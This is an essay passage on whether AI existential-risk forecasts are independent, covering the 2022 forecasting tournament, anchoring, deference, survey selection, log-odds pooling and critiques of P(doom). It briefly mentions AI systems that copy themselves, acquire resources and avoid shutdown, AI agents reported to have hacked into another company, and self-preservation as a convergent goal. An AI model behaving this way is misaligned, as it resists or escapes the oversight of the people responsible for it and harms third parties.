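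Two forecasters can also give the same estimate without either having copied the other, because people who have to name a small probability often pick a round number such as 5%. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, the estimate was 5% both for a superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it causing extinction, although extinction is much more extreme.

### The 2022 tournament

Much of the evidence about shared sources comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts specialised in different risks, about 30 of them in AI.

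Participants first made private forecasts. They then joined teams, where they compared forecasts, argued about them and could revise them. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For years after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. These were the final medians for AI, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left:

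| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

### What the participants had read

The tournament's organisers gave participants background material on each risk, including earlier estimates. One reader of the tournament's report counted seven estimates in the material on AI. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range of 0 to 10%. The reader doubted that the experts' median ended up near 5% by coincidence.

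Some participants openly relied on published estimates. Ezra Karger, who led the research, described one such case in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). An expert had based some forecasts on Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that Ord was just one philosopher, and that the expert was deferring to an opinion instead of giving evidence. Neither made much progress.

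Another participant, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many people had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates as the highest they could respectably give. Such deference would hardly affect the headline figure, the median. If everyone above 10% lowered their forecasts to 10%, the average would fall, but the median would stay at 3% because the same forecast would still be in the middle.

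The spread of the forecasts also counts against widespread copying. Apart from two very low outliers, the AI experts' estimates for 2100 were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The logarithmic midpoint of that range is 3.2%, so a median of 3% can be explained without anchoring. The superforecasters' estimates were even further apart, with the highest 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

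Participants didn't follow Ord on other risks either. The experts' median chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, more than five times Ord's 0.1%, even though Ord used a broader definition and a longer period. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, about 1/330 of Ord's 3.3%. Some participants probably moved their forecasts towards the published numbers, but most can't simply have copied them.

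### Borrowing an argument instead of a number

A forecaster can also borrow the structure of someone's argument and fill in her own probabilities. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had done this with Carlsmith's report, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities.

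| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
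| This ends with humanity losing power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The same participant speculated that an argument in this form favours answers near 5%, because people can't imagine each step clearly and drift towards 50%. This is plausible, since giving 60% to each of six vague premises produces a total of 4.7%, and giving 50% to each produces 1.6%. Forecasters who had never seen Carlsmith's total could therefore reach a similar figure just by using his list of steps.

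The superforecasters used Carlsmith's list of six premises but disagreed with his probabilities. They gave the first three premises together a probability of 42%, twice his 21%, and the last three 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. People who had started from his numbers and adjusted them a little would have stayed much closer to them. The superforecasters' six answers multiply to 0.2%, while their answer to the joint question was 1%. These can differ because a group's combined answers to separate questions don't have to multiply to its combined answer to the joint question.

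Carlsmith didn't defer to the superforecasters either, and moved only somewhat in their direction, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers alone on long-term questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

### How the question is put

Forecasters can share an error without sharing a source if they all answer a question in the same format. As part of the tournament project, Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public about extinction by 2100. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, which fell between the experts' answers and the superforecasters'. The team then gave the same people a list of unlikely events with their probabilities and asked them to answer in odds. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any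 cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

A Bayesian would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 790,000 to 1 against extinction to move from 5% to 1 in 15 million, but these people had received no evidence about extinction.

The lower answers aren't necessarily better. When the team removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that was left. Karger says these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. The team changed both the examples and the format, so the original comparison can't separate their effects. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagree about which mattered more.

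An institute employee commented there that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If a percentage format made everyone's answers ten times too high, an expert median of 3% should have been 0.3%. In 2024 Karger said the team hadn't yet tried the other format on experts or superforecasters.

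### Whom people defer to on timelines

Estimates of AI risk depend partly on when forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive, so a forecaster who adopts someone else's timeline is not estimating the risk fully independently. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply do any human's work, would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

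In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites with many discussions of AI risk, answered a survey on whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common answers. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because they thought some forecasters' views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

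Some of those who named themselves may have been deferring to others without noticing. One user suspected that their seemingly independent view largely reflected the beliefs of people around them and was heavily influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

The survey is only a rough guide. Its respondents chose to take part, didn't say how much weight they gave each person, and may have disagreed about what counts as deferring. But it identifies a few people who could shift many other forecasts by revising their own.

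### Months of debate

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports minimal convergence between the tournament's experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts would have moved closer together if they had deferred to each other. Between the first private forecasts and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points but shrank it by only 18% in log odds, and the superforecasters' median moved away from the experts'. If both groups had given their own and the other group's initial median equal weight in log odds, they would have met at 1.8%.

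Even the fall in the experts' estimates may not have come from the debate. Karger thinks news about AI safety during those months could also explain it. A commenter on the institute's announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have differed from those who left.

Participants partly blame the format. They argued in comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought there was little to gain from more discussion after a couple of weeks. He also saw little sign that either group knew much about AI that he didn't already know. If he was right, the two groups mostly had the same public information and interpreted it differently, so each could have learned little from the other's estimates.

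In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried a more intensive format with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why their estimates changed. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

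Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. Going by participants' own estimates of how they would react, one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. The groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's top questions tended to be about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The groups shared one strong crux, whether independent testers would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this finding a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

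Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

Disagreement about timing helps to explain why the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed less about extinction over longer periods. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, and the gap was smaller still over a thousand years. Anchoring might also have narrowed the gap for 2100, since the best-known earlier estimates were for 2070 or later and both groups could have had them in mind. But it is unlikely to explain the smaller gap over a thousand years, because forecasters had no well-known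 estimate to borrow for that period.

### Deference within groups

Forecasters who won't defer to the other side may still defer heavily to their own. Suppose two worried forecasters start at 10% and 40%, and two sceptics start at 0.1% and 0.5%. If each pair averages its estimates, the worried pair settles on 25% and the sceptics on 0.3%. The gap between the pairs' averages hasn't changed, but four estimates have become two. The lack of convergence in these projects is therefore good evidence that the groups don't defer to each other, but little evidence about whether forecasters defer to others in their own group.

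Rosenberg and colleagues found a sign that forecasters defer to peers in their own group. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether those peers would change their minds about AI risk. A forecaster who would revise her estimate because respected colleagues had revised theirs is deferring to them, even if she reasonably assumes they had a good reason.

Superforecasters may also be less independent of each other than their varied backgrounds suggest. In the tournament, they were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar suggests this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

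Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. People who hear mainly from like-minded colleagues would make this mistake, but so would people who assume that others agree with them. The same participants made extreme forecasts only for the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the questions resolved so far was unrelated to beliefs about existential risk. These early results therefore gave neither side much reason to change its view.

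### Who takes part

Members of a group can also agree because of how the group was formed. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement have long discussed risks from AI. The concerned participants in the 2023 project were recommended by the same community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and also employed Carlsmith. These participants may never have copied anyone's estimate, but people who thought the risk was negligible would have been unlikely to join them.

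Larger surveys have a similar problem. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. The median answer to its most direct question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought assumed an alarmist point of view. If many others declined for the same reason, the median is too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a different criticism, that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. At least 95% of respondents received each of the two types of question that mentioned it. This rules out selection within the survey, but not selection in who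 took part, since 86% of the invited researchers did not.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, and found that their views fell into two clusters, AI as a tool that humans can control and AI as an agent that they may not be able to control. The least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

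Reading about AI safety may make people worried, or worried people may read more about it. Either way, the concerned experts have read more of the same material. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had also been through the same fellowship programme. But unfamiliarity with the subject can't fully explain low estimates, since the sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on it and barely changed their estimates.

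*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) allows a rough comparison between selection and influence. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event where Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case for extinction risk and answered questions. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Before the talk, it was already 34 points above the 16.2% average among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Selection probably accounts for much of that 34-point gap, although the Harvard respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they answered more than two years later.

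The event influenced newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. The audience heard arguments as well as a conclusion, so the changes weren't purely deference. But all 29 people who raised their estimates had attended the same event, so their increases aren't 29 independent pieces of evidence.

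### The shorter timelines of November 2026

In November 2026 two groups of forecasters shortened their AI timelines. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reported in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the update's authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The same month, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

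The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. Revising a forecast because of this evidence isn't deference, but the authors all share it, so their agreement adds little. Sentinel's revision would count as separate evidence if it came from other measurements. If it came from the same estimate, it would add at most a second interpretation, and if Sentinel revised its forecast because the AI Futures Project had, it would add nothing. The new dates alone don't show which of these happened. Temperature markets and the official forecast both changed many times a day, so Crosier could see whether the markets followed the forecast, but groups that revise their timelines every few months provide much less data for this comparison.

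In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that makes human software engineers dispensable moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli's moved by a similar amount. The project's original model based that date on the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete, defined by how long they take a human expert.

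The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the same benchmark, made by members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in April and May 2026. The median expert expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Yet the same experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. That date isn't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's, because the experts used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. But people who follow the same benchmark can reach very different conclusions about what comes after it. They will still share errors if the benchmark exaggerates how useful AI is in real work.

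Kokotajlo was one of the people the forum users deferred to most in 2022. If many forecasters still defer to him, some timelines published after November 2026 will be shorter only because his is.

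## What agreement among AI risk estimates is worth as evidence

Suppose a hundred AI experts all put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 5%. We should conclude that the chance is 5% if they all rely on the same evidence, or if they would have said 5% before seeing any. Otherwise, their agreement could support a much higher or lower number.

### A panel that agrees on 5%

The log odds correction for shared information is

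right log odds = starting log odds + effective number × average shift

The log odds of 5% are −2.944. If all the experts started from 1%, which has log odds of −4.595, the evidence has moved each of them up by 1.651.

1. If they all share one body of evidence, they count as one expert. The result is −4.595 + 1.651 = −2.944, which is 5%.
2. If they count as two independent experts, the result is −4.595 + 2 × 1.651 = −1.293, or about 22%.
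3. If there are 100 experts and ρ is 0.2, they count as 4.81 independent experts. The result is −4.595 + 4.81 × 1.651 = 3.35, or about 97%.

Now suppose the experts started from 20%, which has log odds of −1.386, so the evidence has moved each of them down by 1.558. If they count as one expert, the combined probability is still 5%. If they count as two, the combined log odds are −1.386 − 2 × 1.558 = −4.502, which is a probability of about 1.1%. With 100 experts at ρ = 0.2, the probability falls to about 0.014%.

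| Everyone started from | Count as 1 expert | Count as 2 | 100 experts, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 97% |
| 2% | 5% | 12% | 66% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.1% | 0.014% |

Nobody has measured the starting probability or the correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Borrowing a correlation from another field doesn't help much, because the combined probability still depends heavily on the starting probability. At 0.39, the average correlation Cooke found on panels in other subjects, 100 experts count as 2.5 independent ones, and the combined probability is 39% if the starting probability is 1% and 0.5% if it is 20%.

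The most extreme answers in the table are also hard to believe, because experts with mostly separate evidence wouldn't all give the same forecast. In the model behind the correction, the variance of the experts' shifts is twice the size of the typical shift. A typical shift of 1.651 therefore gives a variance of 3.30, and when ρ is 0.2, 80% of that variance is specific to each expert. The standard deviation of this part is about 1.6 in log odds, so about two thirds of the forecasts should lie between 1% and 21%. A hundred identical answers would suggest that the experts had copied each other or a common source, in which case they count as little more than one expert.

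For AI catastrophe, the effective number of experts is probably close to 1. Most of the evidence is published arguments and test results that any expert can read, and much of what would settle the question doesn't exist yet. But even a little separate evidence matters. If the panel counts as 1.5 experts, a starting probability of 1% leads to a combined estimate of 11%, and a starting probability of 20% leads to 2.4%.

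### Assumptions that real panels break

The calculation assumes that everyone started from the same probability. If one expert moved from 1% to 5% and another from 20% to 5%, their shifts in log odds would almost cancel.

The formula also assumes that the experts are calibrated. If each expert's evidence justifies only half the shift she made, two independent experts who went from 1% to 5% together support 5%, not 22%. One very confident expert can also outweigh the others. An expert who goes from 1% to 99.99% has shifted by 13.8 in log odds, about as much as eight experts who go from 1% to 5% combined, and the formula counts this as strong evidence even if it is only overconfidence.

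A third assumption is that all the estimates are equally good. The formula gives someone who spent years on the question the same weight as someone who spent two minutes on a survey.

Finally, when a panel's headline estimate is 5%, its members' individual estimates usually vary. Among the 1,321 answers that Kestin and Soares cite from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% but the mean was more than three times that, so some answers must have been far higher. The correction requires the average log odds, which can't be calculated from the mean and median.

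### What resolved questions can settle

A good record on other questions could show which forecasters are calibrated. Before the 2022 tournament on existential risk, Karger and colleagues warned that forecasters on this subject learn slowly whether they were accurate, and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with what happened.

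Both groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of three language model tests and one mathematics contest.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
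| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four outcomes favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models probably explains most of the outcomes, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

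Across all subjects, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

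The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but taking the median couldn't remove the error that both groups made about AI progress. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The medians did slightly better than the no-change rule but didn't beat the trend rule.

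Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to participants' estimates of long-term risk, but that doesn't show the high and low estimates are equally good. With at most 38 questions per person, luck affects the accuracy scores a lot, which would hide a weak relationship. And skill at predicting test scores or hydrogen prices might have little to do with skill at judging whether people can control a superintelligent system.

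The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would be 9-to-1 evidence for the experts' view on that question, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous AGI is once it exists, on which the groups also disagree.

Forecasts of smaller disasters might be a closer proxy. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast losses from AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The AI systems put the probability of deaths on the largest scale below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Outcomes will test the forecasts of smaller losses first, but a forecaster who is right about accidents that kill a thousand people could still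 be wrong about one that kills a billion.

### Whether the probabilities should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that these estimates are little more than guesses and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of them. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

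One way to estimate a risk is to look at similar past events, called a reference class, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers. But extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether we will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is also a problem for the panel calculation, since different reference classes suggest different starting probabilities.

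A forecaster could instead rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they understand the physics, so they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's personal judgment, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think no record could be good enough, partly because overestimating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that he never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate forecaster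 had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

This figure assumes that Fay and Gus forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck on the everyday questions affects both equally, and about 80,000 events are enough. Only about 800 of these have a true probability below 1%, and the two forecasters differ only on those. Gus gives all 800 a 1% chance, so about eight would happen if he were right, but only about four will. A test made up of rare events could therefore show his error with hundreds of questions. But it would be hard to find hundreds of rare events that resemble extinction from AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious objection.

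Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability has a reason to report the higher end of her range. Under the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, she scores badly if she gives almost no chance to something that then happens. But as they acknowledge in a note, she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the mean is about 0.5%. About 0.5% of such events would happen, so that estimate isn't inflated.

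The 2022 tournament's medians are now public, so forecasters in a future tournament that uses reciprocal scoring could converge on them without any new evidence.

In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface saying that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They worry that policymakers will mistake these numbers for the output of a validated method, though they don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) raises a similar worry about the public, who mostly hear probabilities in weather forecasts, polls and surgery odds. If a financial adviser told you that your portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust,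 you would be angry to learn that the number was a guess.

#### Replies

Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy, complement tools such as scenario planning, and let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that don't repeat. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this in principle but object that these particular estimates are unreliable.

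Policymakers' decisions imply probabilities even when they don't state any. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of disaster without the measure is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

The government doesn't need a precise estimate to make this decision. If the panel that agrees on 5% counts as 1.5 experts, the answers of 2.4% and 11% are both far above the 0.2% threshold. For a measure that is justified only above 5%, the decision would depend on the unknown starting probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* uses a threshold in a similar way, arguing that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify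 precautions and urgent research.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. One of their readers objected that because the risk is uncertain, policies should also make sense if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

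Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which an overall probability doesn't measure. If we were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. In the safety example, the claim that the measure would halve the risk matters as much as the probability and may be even harder to justify.

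Dependence between forecasters is a reason to give a consensus less weight, but it doesn't show that the consensus is wrong. If everyone on a panel copied a 5% estimate from one careful study, the panel would add no evidence, but the study would be as good as before. The same goes for low estimates, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Disagreement does not make every estimate worthless. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", but she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if we trust anyone's estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because trained forecasters tend to do better than experts. The results from 2025 weaken that argument, at least for AI.

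### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. A single number doesn't show whether an expert knows a lot or almost nothing.

In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The six sides divide into three shares: certainty of a star (C = 1/6), certainty of no star (N = 2/6) and ignorance (I = 3/6). Three measures follow from these shares.

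- **Belief** is C, the strength of the evidence for a star, which is 17%.
- **Plausibility** is 1 − N, whatever the evidence against a star leaves open, which is 67%.
- **Probability** is C/(C + N), the share of stars among the sides you have seen, which is 33%.

Two experts who both say 25% could mean very different things. One might assign a share of 0.25 to catastrophe and 0.75 to no catastrophe, with nothing left uncommitted, so that her belief and plausibility are both 25%. The other might assign 0.001 to catastrophe and 0.003 to no catastrophe, and leave 0.996 uncommitted. This second expert has almost no evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but considers it 99.7% plausible because she has almost no evidence against it.

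Lohn then combines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The result depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. If they represent evidence against it, multiplying the experts' shares gives 0.03 for agreement that it will happen, 0.68 for agreement that it won't, and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the rest to sum to 1, so belief in a catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

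| The remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Adding the two experts' log odds also gives 4.2% if the starting probability is 50%. With a starting probability of 1%, the same two reports would give 81%. Lohn's method therefore still depends on a starting probability, which in this case is an unstated 50%.

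Both rules also require independent experts. If a hundred independent experts each had a belief of 5% and were otherwise ignorant, their combined belief would be 99.4%. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which averages their log odds and gives 17% for the pair at 15% and 20%.

Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Belief and plausibility are also harder to check than probabilities, because a belief of 5% and a plausibility of 60% don't predict any particular frequency.

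Lohn's most useful suggestion is that policymakers ask not only for a probability but also how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would help interpret the panel that agrees on 5%. An expert who moved up from 1% should mostly have evidence for a catastrophe, and one who moved down from 20% should mostly have evidence against it.

### How far to defer to one prominent forecaster

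A reader could defer to the person who has studied the problem longest instead of combining many estimates. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues against deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky in this way, after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else and that he and Bostrom did the most to develop the arguments. But he thinks Yudkowsky has a track record of dramatic and overconfident predictions.

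In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would likely cause human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power making a discovery that would rapidly transform the world. AI has since advanced by using huge amounts of computing power and data.

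Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He was especially concerned about newcomers, who might defer to well-known figures directly or adopt their views through a chain of other people.

The critic admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes. Such a list can show that someone has made serious mistakes, but not how often he is right. One commenter replied that a mixed record comes with original work in a new field, and that readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his views a lot of weight. The commenter added that comparing records favours people who report all-things-considered views, because those views draw on other people's. If everyone then defers to these people, they will be deferring to people who were themselves deferring.

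Another commenter explained why the exact number matters to people who fund research. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the value of that work falls by less than half.

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that his post hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's experience against his mistakes, so its main conclusion lacked support. He also said he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might drop one about whether a theorem on rational choice can be used to predict how advanced AI will behave. He still thought that influential people's track records deserve public discussion, and that being early to an idea doesn't make someone a reliable judge of it, since people can be early because they're overconfident.

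This seems right. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments, and readers can do that without adopting his probability. The commenter's plan to discount his estimate for overconfidence and then defer to it is harder to carry out, because nobody knows how large the discount should be.

### Checking a published set of estimates

In September 2026 a warning about AI spread widely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Harford notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had also called 10% "not unreasonable", while adding that nobody really knows how to estimate it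 sensibly. Readers can check four things to judge how much such agreement is worth as evidence.

The value of agreement as evidence depends partly on whether the forecasters had seen each other's numbers. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company, and 10% was already a familiar figure from Ord's book, so their estimates and Ord's are unlikely to be three independent judgments. Organised panels usually describe their procedure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes one in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them and then revise them, and the researchers combine only the revised estimates. The first estimates are worth finding too, because they show how far the experts agreed before the discussion.

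Estimates that agree may rest on the same evidence. AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company, for example, and if ten people raised their estimates because of this incident, it should still count as one piece of evidence. The same people may also appear in several surveys. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts are scarce, especially those who understand both AI development and the fields in which AI might do harm. Some participants wanted to test language models as substitutes, but using them would create another shared source.

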